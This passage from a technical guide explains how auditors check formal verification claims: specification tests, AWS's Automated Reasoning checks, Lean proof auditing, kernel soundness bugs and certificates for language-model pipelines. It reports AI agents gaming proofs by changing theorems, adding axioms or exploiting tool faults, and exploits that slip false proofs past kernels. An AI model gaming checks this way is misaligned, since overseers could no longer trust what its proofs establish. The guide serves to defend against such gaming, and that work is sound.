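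With v = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s², the formula requires a gap of more than 10 metres. If the gap is 11 metres and the front car, travelling at 20 m/s, starts to brake at 3 m/s², the closing speed falls by only 2 m/s every second. The rear car then needs a gap of 25 metres, so the cars collide even though the network braked exactly as the proof requires.

Komendantskaya divides a proof about a car controlled by a neural network into three claims. The first is about the network's raw numbers, the second is about the distances and speeds those numbers represent, and the third is about the whole car. A neural network solver can prove only the first, and the third assumes constant speed. An auditor who has checked the solver's certificate still has to find out what connects it to the claim about the whole car.

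Hardware assumptions are just as easy to miss, as the investigations of Toyota's electronic throttle showed. In 2010 the US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers whether electronics could explain reports of cars accelerating by themselves. NASA reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic fault that explained them, but that this did not prove such a fault could not occur. The engineers believed that the main processor's working memory had error detection and correction, which repairs stored bits that flip by accident.

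In 2013 Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash, testified that the memory in the 2005 Camry had no such protection and that NASA had been wrong to believe it did. The jury found Toyota liable, but the verdict does not establish that a flipped bit caused the crash, and Toyota denied that its software was to blame. Analysis of source code normally assumes that a variable keeps the value the program last gave it. Without memory protection, a flipped bit can give x2 one value in the first line of the running example and another in the second, as the second sensor reading did. The source code doesn't show whether the memory is protected, so an auditor should check the chip or its data sheet.

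### Four tests of a specification

The auditor writes a formal version of the property from the plain-language verdict before looking at the issuer's version, then uses a solver to check whether the two are equivalent. The solver searches for a case that the issuer's version allows and the auditor's forbids, then for the reverse. If it shows that neither kind of case exists, the two versions mean the same thing.

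The auditor should leave the program out of these queries. In the running example, "h1 ≤ 1" and "y ≤ 1" are both true of the program for every input, so a solver given the program's formulas would find no difference between them. Given only y = h1 + h2, it finds h1 = 1, h2 = 1, which satisfies the issuer's "h1 ≤ 1" but violates "y ≤ 1". The test is weaker if the auditor has read the issuer's documents first, because both sides may then share a misunderstanding.

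**The auditor looks for behaviour that the specification wrongly allows.** Ma and colleagues have auditors try to write an incorrect program that still verifies. One of their tasks concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram because it computed the edges of the plot from too few points. The obvious specification, that every point must lie inside the plotted box, would accept a program that always drew an enormous box, so Ma and colleagues also require that some point touch each side.

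Ma and colleagues' auditors also look for the opposite fault, a specification so strict that correct code fails it. An issuer whose proof fails for this reason may be tempted to narrow the input range until the proof succeeds, so an unexpectedly narrow range is worth questioning.

A plain description of everything an access rule permits can be easier to review than the rule itself. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) built a tool that produces such descriptions for cloud access policies and checks them mathematically against the policies. In their user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

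**The auditor can test the specification by altering the program and checking whether the proof still passes.** One altered program is the earlier faulty version of the running example, which has 0.5 instead of 1 at the end of its second line. The proof should fail for this version, but it passes with the specification "h1 ≤ 1", which shows that the specification is too weak. The auditor has to generate and solve the query again for each altered program, because the old certificate applies only to the original. A proof that still passes does not always indicate a weak specification. For example, changing the same number to 1.1 only lowers the output, so the proof should pass.

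Ma and colleagues automate this by changing one operator at a time and requiring that most of the altered programs fail, and that the original, buggy code fail too. Random alteration can be slow on a large system. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables pieces of code at random, and tried it on three IronFleet functions. To rediscover the missing rule about repeated requests, it needed an average of 18 attempts on one function, 377 on another and 8,015 on the third. IronFleet has descriptions of its behaviour at two levels that must agree, so the tool had to find matching changes in both by chance.

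**The auditor should confirm that the assumptions can all hold at once.** To do this, the auditor uses the solver to look for one input that meets every assumption. No input satisfies "1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0", so a proof that assumes this range is vacuous. An input from the system's logs is better than one the solver generates, because it shows that the assumptions have held at least once in service. The auditor should repeat the test inside each "if" branch that contains a check, since Chapar's faulty check was reachable but could not fail. Another quick test is to try to prove something plainly false with the tool, such as y ≤ −5. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or the tool is broken. Axioms declared in a proof assistant can also contradict each other.

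### Specifications written by language models

Issuers increasingly have language models write the specification as well as the program. Ma and colleagues tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. For each task, they gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, only the report and the existing code, and asked it for a formal specification and a program that satisfied it. Three language models then audited each specification, trying to find flaws in it. A specification passed if a majority of these auditors accepted it on all five of the researchers' criteria.

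On average over three verification languages, the auditors rejected 44% of the specifications. By far the most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was describing some functions correctly but leaving out others that the repair needed. Writing "h1 ≤ 1" is the same fault. About 13% of the specifications were too strict, and each of the remaining faults affected less than 4%. Ma and colleagues describe the panel's verdicts as evidence, not proof, so the 44% is an estimate.

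The model fixed about 85% of the problems without a specification, and no more when it wrote its own and verified its repair against it. A correct specification raised the figure to 95%. The auditors rejected 92% of the specifications for failed repairs, but also 51% of those for successful ones. A bad specification is therefore poor evidence that the program is wrong, but a proof against it adds little assurance.

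*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports that an AI agent working without the paper's fixed sequence of verification stages produced proofs for 98% of 103 correct programs and 98% of 103 incorrect ones. A sound proof of a false claim is impossible, so for the incorrect programs the agent must have proved some other claim, relied on a false assumption or exploited a fault in the tools. Checking only whether a proof existed would have been no better than chance at telling the correct programs from the incorrect ones.

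### A deployed service that translates policies into logic

Since August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered all its customers a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describe the steps:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. Language models extract a list of variables and a set of rules from it, mostly in if-then form, and write them in formal logic.
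2. The service scores how completely and how accurately the rules reflect the document, and links each rule to the statements that support it. The customer reviews, edits and tests the rules, then saves a fixed version.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations are equivalent.
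4. If the score reaches a threshold that the customer sets, an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false logic, compares the translated answer with the rules.
5. The service returns a result. VALID means that the answer follows from the rules and the stated facts, and INVALID that it contradicts them. SATISFIABLE means that it could be true or false depending on facts nobody mentioned. IMPOSSIBLE means that the facts or rules contradict each other, so the service does not report a vacuous proof as VALID.

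The service never blocks an answer itself. The customer's software receives the result and decides what to do.

In AWS's own example, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible. The translation sets the variable tenureMonths to 18, and the solver returns VALID. If she had written "18 weeks" and the models had still set tenureMonths to 18, the solver would have received the same formula and returned VALID again, although she would have worked there for only about four months. Improving the solver could not prevent this error, because the solver does not receive the word "weeks".

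An error in the first step does more damage because a wrong rule affects every answer that depends on it. The confidence score doesn't apply to that step because it measures agreement about the question and answer, not the policy.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), by Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, proves that if a solver gives the same verdict for a faithful translation and an unfaithful one, a detection method that looks only at the verdict must give both the same score and so cannot tell them apart. In the paper's simplest example, the unfaithful translation reverses a "greater than" sign, and the solver still finds both versions satisfiable.

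The argument doesn't apply to methods that also read the original text or compare several translations, so Singh and colleagues tested some of these methods on 950 machine translations of 197 problems, of which 260 were unfaithful but gave the expected verdict. The score in the table is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen faithful translation above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The round-trip figure comes from a different set of 488 translations.

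| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Solver verdict alone | 0.500 |
| Translate back into English and compare | 0.578 |
| Agreement among five translations | 0.863 |
| Language model trained to spot unfaithful translations | 0.961 |

Agreement among translations resembles AWS's confidence score, although AWS uses several different models. Checking for agreement helps a good deal but misses errors that the translations share. The low round-trip score is more surprising. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a fuller version for legal text. Their method translates the formula back into English, formalises that English again and uses a solver to compare the two formulas. They evaluated it on two Texas codes. Singh and colleagues judged every translation against a single reference formula and used different material, so their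 result doesn't show that the method fails on statutes. The trained model scored best, but relying on it would add a language model to the auditor's trusted base.

AWS's accuracy claims are hard to compare with these results. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). "Up to" makes this a best case, not an average. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the published research behind the service, reports more than 99% "soundness" on its benchmarks, meaning that the method almost never labels an invalid answer as valid. A system can achieve that partly by seldom answering VALID. According to AWS's guide,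 a higher confidence threshold gives more accurate results but marks more inputs as ambiguous. An auditor needs to know how often VALID is wrong and how often the service gives a definite answer, both measured on the customer's own policy.

The company's documents also differ on what VALID means. A reference page for programmers, AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, defines it as "definitively true", with no other possible interpretation. The user guide warns that the translation may contain errors and that VALID covers only the parts of the text that the service translated. Its example is a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may label the claim VALID.

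The service returns each VALID result with the translation, the rules that support the result and a list of any passages left untranslated. The auditor can use a different solver to check whether the stated facts and those rules leave any way for the answer to be false. This check is the easy part, and the auditor should spend most of the time comparing the rules with the policy document, and the translation with what the customer and the chatbot wrote.

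### Can AI requirements be specified at all?

A parental leave policy exists in writing, but for many uses of neural networks, nobody has a precise statement of the requirement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes an exception, ACAS Xu. This network, the oldest benchmark in the field, advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Its five inputs are measurements such as distance and relative speed, and its engineers could write nine formal properties. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

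The second case is a network that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. A formal version of "recognises every pedestrian" would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and the network would be unnecessary if anyone could write that definition. It is also unclear which inputs the specification should cover, because most possible images are noise and there is usually no mathematical description of the images a camera will produce.

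The usual substitute is *robustness*, which requires that the network's output change by at most δ for any image within a small distance ε of a known image x̂. A solver can check this, but it is much weaker than the original requirement. A network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post in x̂ and all similar images is still robust around x̂. The proof also covers only images close to the chosen ones.

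Even robustness can be hard to review. The property takes one line to state, but in VNN-LIB, the standard query format for neural network solvers, it becomes a file of a couple of thousand lines for a small image. The format has no formally defined meaning, so an auditor may have no authoritative source for what a line requires. Newer languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let people write a short version of the property, from which software generates the queries. An auditor can read the short version but has to trust or check the generator.

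Supporters of quantitative safety guarantees reply that a guarantee can be useful without capturing everything people want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The specification can then refer to the distance between a car and a person without defining a person in pixels. The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of harm, which suits systems that nobody can make perfectly safe.

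This is a good answer where the harm is physical and measurable, or where written rules already exist. It works less well for requirements such as "gives honest advice", which have no agreed measure. Even in the favourable cases, much of the difficulty shifts to making the world model accurate. Under Komendantskaya's constant-speed model, the probability of a collision is zero however often real drivers brake. An auditor who receives a bound of one in a million therefore has to ask how well the model predicts events its builders did not use to construct it.

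If the requirement has no formal statement, an auditor can ask the issuer to narrow the verdict to what the proof covers. For example, "the vision system is safe" might become "changing any pixel of these 5,000 test images by up to 1% does not change the label". The narrower claim will reassure fewer customers, but an auditor can reproduce it.

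## Machine-checked proofs: rebuilding them and listing what they assume

After settling what the formal statement means, the auditor checks whether the issuer has proved it. The proof usually arrives as a project for a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). The auditor can rebuild the project with one command, but the build can succeed even if the verdict is unproved.

### How a proof reaches the kernel

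A person or an AI agent proves the running example's verdict in Lean by writing a series of commands called *tactics*. One tactic splits the problem into the four cases for the two ReLU units. If both units are above zero, then y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2x1 − 1. Another tactic searches for a combination of the assumptions that proves the limit, and finds that doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives 2x1 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 1. The other three cases are easier.

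Tactics are complicated programs and may have bugs. In Lean and Rocq they produce a *proof term*, which records the whole argument in a very small language. Each step applies a basic rule of the logic, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A proposition is a type, as "integer" is in ordinary programming, and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program never multiplies a number by a word. If a bug made a tactic derive 2x1 ≤ 1 from x1 ≤ 1, no rule would justify the step and the kernel would reject the term. For this reason *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a Lean proof about a cryptographic system, leaves Lean's automation out of the trusted base.

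Isabelle provides the same protection in a different way. Its kernel contains the only functions that can create an object of type "theorem", so every tactic has to call them. Isabelle normally doesn't keep a full record of the steps, so the auditor checks the proof by running the scripts again.

### Why a successful build is not an audit

*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that write Rocq proofs about real-time software, where the usual question is whether every task will finish by its deadline. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system proved 17 of 24 theorems from the research literature, while none of the five systems compared with it proved more than three. Some of the proofs contain hundreds of tactics, so few people would want to read them.

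Liu and colleagues don't accept an agent's claim to have finished, or even a successful compilation, as evidence of a proof, because an agent can make a file compile by changing the theorem, weakening a definition or adding an axiom. In the running example, an agent that couldn't prove the limit might redefine h2 as 0, which would make the proof easy while leaving the theorem's text, "y ≤ 1", unchanged.

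Their audit runs in a separate process and has three steps:

1. Rocq must accept the file with no unfinished goals.
2. The proof may contain only commands that advance it or look something up. A command that declares an axiom or changes the notation leads to rejection.
3. Everything outside the proof must match a copy that the system saved before the agent started, except for imports from two trusted libraries. The agent can read those libraries but not alter them.

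This audit examines the source file, not the proof term, so its trusted base includes the Rocq compiler, the permitted tactics, the two libraries, a plug-in that parses the file, and the audit script, which nobody has formally verified. A bug in any of these could let an invalid proof through even if the kernel is sound. The third step also requires a trustworthy copy of the theorem made before the agent began work. An outside auditor may not have one, because the issuer's agents may have written the theorem as well as the proof.

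### Rebuilding a proof step by step

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs whose authors may be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed proofs by AI systems in this group. An auditor should use these stricter checks for any issuer's proof, because the issuer benefits if the proof passes.

| Action | What it rules out | What can still get through |
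| --- | --- | --- |
| Pin the versions of the proof assistant and libraries | A different result caused by changed definitions or tools | Faults in the pinned versions |
| Delete the compiled files and rebuild from source | Compiled proofs that are out of date or that someone has altered | Unfinished proofs, which cause only warnings in Lean |
| Compare the theorem and its definitions with a trusted copy | A proof of some other theorem | A mistake in the trusted copy |
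| Search the source for unfinished proofs | Gaps that the issuer's own files openly mark | Gaps in libraries or behind custom commands |
| List every axiom the theorem uses | Gaps anywhere in the proof, and undisclosed axioms | Assumptions written into the theorem as conditions |
| Find steps that rely on the compiler | Hidden dependence on compiled code | Errors in any such steps the auditor accepts |
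| Re-check with an independent kernel | Theorems that bypassed the first kernel, and bugs found only in that kernel | Bugs that both kernels share |

**The auditor should rebuild the proofs in a sandbox.** Lean tactics can perform any action on the computer while they run, so a malicious library could take over the auditor's machine and falsify the results of every later check.

**A tool called Comparator can compare the statements.** The auditor writes the theorem, without its proof, in a "challenge" file. Comparator builds the issuer's project in a sandbox and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it runs the proof through the kernel again and checks that the theorem matches the challenge. This catches a library that changes Lean's notation so that "y ≤ 1" in the issuer's file means "y ≤ 2". According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the auditor can also give Comparator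 a list of permitted axioms and switch on a second kernel.

If the formal version came from a paper, someone also has to compare the two by hand. For *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026), a programming languages paper, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the first Lean version from a draft. The researchers then compared its definitions and theorem statements with the paper's, and reported the one notable difference and the axioms used. An auditor can reasonably ask an issuer to do the same. The comparison takes much less work than reading all 3,600 lines of Lean, because the kernel checks the proofs.

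**The axiom list exposes gaps that a text search misses.** A Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean inserts an axiom, sorryAx, that proves any statement. Lean's editor still marks a theorem as proved if the gap is in another theorem it relies on. The command "#print axioms" traces all these dependencies. Rocq's equivalent is "Print Assumptions", and Isabelle can list the results its kernel accepted without proof.

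Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. The first, propext, treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other. Classical.choice picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty. Quot.sound makes objects equal when the author has chosen to treat them as equivalent, such as 1/2 and 2/4. The auditor should ask for a justification of any other axiom and generate the list of axioms independently, because the issuer can change its own test. This happened in _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026), a project in which AI systems helped to formalise a result from quantum complexity theory. An unproved placeholder entered the project early, so the researchers made the build fail if the main theorem used any unexpected axiom. A later change relaxed that test while a supporting result still depended on sorryAx, the axiom Lean uses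 for unproved placeholders. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the researchers restored the test and proved the missing result.

Even an accurate list leaves out assumptions that appear as conditions in the theorem. Suppose the issuer of the running example proves "if h2 ≤ 1 − h1, then y ≤ 1". The proof takes one line of algebra and needs no unusual axiom, but the condition is the verdict rearranged. The auditor has to find such conditions by reading the theorem. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute cautioned that "#print axioms" is user-interface code that may have bugs, and argued that a strict checker should not depend on it.

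**Some proofs rely on the compiler because the kernel calculates slowly.** Suppose part of a proof requires testing y ≤ 1 at all 10,201 points of the earlier grid. The author can have Lean compile the test, run it and accept the answer. Lean then lists the axiom Lean.trustCompiler, and the trusted base now includes the compiler and any faster code that programmers have substituted for library functions. If the compiled code and the kernel would give different answers, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement. Comparator can't check these steps because it has no access to the compiler. The auditor can ask the issuer to repeat the calculation in the kernel, or name the compiler as an assumption in the audit report.

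**A theorem can also enter a Lean project without passing through the kernel.** *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean users, gives an example. A low-level command can switch off kernel checking and then add the proposition False as a proved theorem. The service's fast check accepts this theorem because it assumes that everything in the project came through the kernel. The tool lean4checker rechecks every stored proof in the kernel from a clean start, and rejects the theorem. An auditor needs this replay because the fast check is suitable only for users who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

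### When the kernel is wrong

A *soundness bug* in a kernel lets someone prove False (*The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). Any statement follows from False, so one such bug is enough to "prove" any verdict, including y ≤ −5. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history. The developers of its successor, Lean 4, fixed several in July and August 2026, most of them found by people using AI systems.

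The first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was relatively harmless. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat, and Comparator was not affected.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to a post-mortem quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had skipped some checks on data types defined inside other data types. The Lean Language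 Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even through Comparator, which uses the same kernel by default.

An independent kernel helps here because its programmers may not have made the same mistake. Lean has several, including nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the Rust programming language, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean. The results for nanoda were mixed. The last three faults in the table are taken from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models.

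| Fault in Lean | What nanoda did with the false proof |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel skipped checks on nested data types | Rejected it, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit this fault and a separate bug in nanoda |
| The kernel's comparisons of two expressions could depend on which others it had compared before | Rejected it |
| The kernel misjudged whether certain expressions were propositions | Accepted it |
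| A memory counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Nanoda was not affected |

The comparison fault involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition, which sometimes misses an equality. To save time, the kernel also stored earlier results and combined them. If it had already matched A with B and B with C, it would accept that A equals C, even when a direct test would have failed. An attacker could arrange the comparisons so that the kernel built two parts of one definition on conflicting answers, then derive False from the conflict.

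Separately written kernels don't always fail independently, as the fault that nanoda shared shows. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have caught it, which is a reason to use more than one extra kernel when much depends on the verdict. The auditor should also use current versions. Kumar's combined attack relied on a bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed, and the fixes for the last three faults in the table first appeared in Lean 4.33.1 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, 2026).

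These discoveries cast little doubt on older proofs by honest authors, because the last three faults all require deliberately constructed input, and Kumar's bug also required a malicious program. But an issuer who wants to deceive an auditor could construct such input, and AI systems have made the faults easier to find. If two kernels disagree about a proof, the auditor should report the verdict as "not reproduced" until someone determines which kernel is wrong.

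### A certificate about scores from a language model

An issuer may use a proof assistant for only part of an AI system, because nobody can state formally what the rest should do. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) takes this approach to assessing how far a patent covers a product. A language model divides the patent claim into elements and scores how well the product's documents match each one. Lean then combines the scores, accounting for which elements depend on others, and issues a certificate that this calculation is correct.

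Suppose, to simplify, that three independent elements have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The coverage is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81. If the model misread a data sheet and the second score should have been 0.1, the correct coverage is 0.60. The certificate for 0.81 is still valid, because it establishes only that the weights and the model's scores give 0.81. Koomullil compares the system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures someone types in.

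Lean has checked less than the paper's title implies. The Lean proofs cover the central coverage calculation, but most of the theorems about other uses, such as testing different readings of a claim, are only sketched informally. The only case study uses an invented claim about a memory module, so there is no court decision to compare it with.

### Koomullil's certificates for language-model pipelines

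Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (May 2026) extends the idea to language-model systems in general. Lean takes the model's output as given and checks the calculations that follow. In one example, a medical assistant recommends a drug. Its answer includes the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range, but the drug's label, which the system had retrieved, contradicts this. A score that counts only supporting evidence could still be 95%. Koomullil's system also scores contradictions and withholds the answer if they carry too much weight.

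The certificate proves that the system applied this rule correctly to the scores. Another language model produces those scores, so if it doesn't detect the contradiction, the system releases the bad advice with a valid certificate. In Koomullil's test on HotpotQA, a public set of questions, the rule caught every contradiction he had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler similarity score had to wrongly block at least 26.6% to catch every contradiction. Koomullil reports that he revised his hypotheses while developing the test, so the result is less convincing than success at the first attempt would have been.

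To audit a certificate, the auditor checks the hash of the recorded model output, runs Lean's kernel on the certificate, lists the axioms it relies on and confirms that the certified answer is the one the user received. Because the auditor doesn't examine how the model reached its output, the audit doesn't require the model's weights or prompts and, according to Koomullil, takes less than a second of kernel time for a realistic case.

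Koomullil listed the axioms behind 46 definitions and theorems in his Lean code. Seventeen use no axioms at all. The other 29 use only Lean's three standard axioms and extra assumptions that he names. None uses "sorry" or relies on the compiler. He sorts the extra assumptions into three groups:

- Some are textbook theorems, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that he hadn't yet connected to Lean's mathematics library.
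- Others concern cryptography, for example that nobody can find two files with the same hash.
- The remaining five are judgements by models or people, which no mathematical proof can replace.

| Name in the code | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| ParaphraseOracle | Someone has correctly sorted rewordings of a text into those that keep its meaning and those that change it |
| SignedSupportOracle | A model has correctly judged whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it |
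| DecompositionOracle | The separate claims together amount to the original answer |
| StepConfidenceOracle | The score for each reasoning step is no higher than the probability that the step is correct |
| IIDSamples | Repeated answers from the model are independent samples from one distribution |

Under Koomullil's definition, a certificate is valid if it uses only the standard axioms and those it declares. An issuer could satisfy this by declaring the verdict as an axiom, so the auditor has to read every declared assumption, not just confirm that it is on the list. This includes textbook theorems, because a mistake in writing one down could make it false. For each of the five judgements, Koomullil recommends that the auditor ask for test results on the kind of material the system handles, and that the issuer repeat the tests regularly. Without this evidence, he does not consider the system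 auditable, even if every kernel check passes.

Koomullil's code uses a preliminary version of Lean 4.30. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected by the bug behind Kumar's false disproof. Koomullil's proofs show no sign of exploiting it, but an auditor should still rebuild them with his version and then check them with a current kernel.

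### Testing the certificates on an agent

Koomullil also tested certificates for an AI agent's actions. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, carried out five file-management tasks in a sandbox. Before each action, a Lean-checked gate compared the action with written rules, such as limits on the file's folder, its age and how many files the agent had already deleted. Koomullil first planned to trick the agent with malicious instructions, but it refused more than 95% of them. He therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly, so the test covered the gate but not the agent.

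The gate blocked 12 of the 18 attempts (67%). A *deny-list*, which blocks commands that match forbidden patterns, blocked 28%. Neither blocked any of the six legitimate actions that changed or deleted files. The gate missed the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance, which he reports as a failure. The rates are also very uncertain because there were so few attempts. His 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 89% for the gate and 11% to 50% for the deny-list.

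All six misses came from the rules. Five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, so the gate correctly permitted them, and it blocked the sixth deletion. Whether the first five should have counted as unsafe is debatable. The other miss was an inserted command to move a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on their age. The proof that every permitted action satisfies the rules uses no axioms and held throughout the test, but it doesn't show that the rules cover every unsafe action.

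Koomullil, who works at the company Ascendr, wrote both papers alone. He also wrote the rules, chose the attacks by hand and ran five of the 30 tasks he had planned, so the test gives little indication of how the gate would perform against attackers who choose their own targets.

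## Solver answers: checking a certificate instead of trusting the run

Proofs about software often leave the largest calculations to a solver. A Lean project may then contain an axiom that amounts to "the solver found no counterexample", which the kernel accepts without evidence. For a neural network, the solver's answer may be the entire proof. The auditor can test the answer by running the solver again or by checking a certificate.

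### Running the solver again

Re-running takes only the query, the solver and about as much time as the original run. It can expose a temporary hardware fault or an edited answer file, but rarely a bug in the solver. If a bug makes the solver drop the case where both units of the running example are active, every run will drop it and miss any violation that occurs only there. Rounding errors usually recur too, because the same program does the same arithmetic in the same order.

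Running a different solver is a better test because its programmers may not have made the same mistake. But the auditor then has to trust a second large program, which may share components with the first. Many neural network verifiers, for example, call an outside package such as Gurobi to handle linear constraints.

An auditor who checks a certificate has to trust only the checker and the query, not any solver. How long checking takes is hard to predict. In published experiments, it has ranged from less than a thousandth of the solver's time to more than ten thousand times the solver's time.

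### Clausal proofs

The simplest certificates come from SAT solvers, which work with variables that are either true or false. A *clause* is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. A *clausal proof* adds new clauses one at a time, each following from the clauses already there, until it reaches a contradiction. The earlier certificate for "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" is a clausal proof that adds the clause "x" and then derives the contradiction.

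The checker tests each new clause by *reverse unit propagation*. It assumes the clause is false, then looks for an existing clause with only one alternative left, which must therefore hold. It repeats this until some clause has no alternatives left. In the earlier certificate, "x" follows from clauses 1 and 2 in this way. Gocht and colleagues describe such facts as ones that may not be obvious until somebody states them.

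The solver finds the useful intermediate clauses. Without the step that adds "x", the checker would make no progress, because each of the four original clauses still has two open alternatives and so forces no value. A typical SAT solver learns a new clause whenever its search reaches a dead end, so it can produce a proof by writing each learned clause to a file.

DRAT, the standard format for these proofs, doesn't record which earlier clauses justify a step, so the checker has to search for them. A related format, LRAT, lists them as hints. Formally verified checkers usually read LRAT, and a separate program adds the hints beforehand. Nobody has to trust that program, because a wrong hint can only cause a rejection. Suppose it gave the hint "1, 3" for the clause "x". Clause 1 would still force y to be true, but clause 3, "not x or y", would then hold. Without a contradiction, the checker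 would reject the step, even though x does follow from the four clauses.

### The running example, proved in full

The query for the running example is whether any x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 give y > 1. Many verifiers start with *interval bounds*, which they compute by carrying the range of each quantity forward through the network. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 is at most 1. The same reasoning gives h2 ≤ 1, and therefore y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the verdict. h1 reaches 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and h2 reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, so they can't both equal 1 at once.

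The solver therefore splits the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is *active* if the quantity inside it is above zero, and it then outputs that quantity unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In each case y has a linear formula.

| Active units | Formula for y | The query "1 < y", rearranged | Input limits to add | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 2·x1 − 1 | −2·x1 < −2 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | 0 < 0 |
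| Only h1 | x1 − x2 | −x1 + x2 < −1 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (−x2 ≤ 0) | 0 < 0 |
| Only h2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | −x1 − x2 < −2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | 0 < 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 < −1 | None | 0 < −1 |

In every row the variables cancel and leave a false statement, so no input in that case satisfies the query. Because the four cases cover all inputs, this proves the verdict.

The multipliers in each row are a *Farkas certificate*. Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that one exists whenever a finite set of linear constraints has no solution. To state what the checker tests, write the constraints as A·v ≤ b, where v lists the variables and each row of A is one constraint, and write the multipliers as a list λ. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker then confirms three things:

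- no multiplier is negative (λ ≥ 0)
- the variables cancel (λᵀA = 0)
- the right-hand sides add up to a negative number (λᵀb < 0)

A total of exactly zero is enough in the running example, because the query is a strict inequality and 0 < 0 is false.

### Certificates that fail the check

If the certificate for the case with both units active gives the multiplier 1 instead of 2, the sum is −x1 < −1. The checker rejects the certificate because the variable hasn't cancelled. The verdict is still true, and an auditor could repair this certificate by hand.

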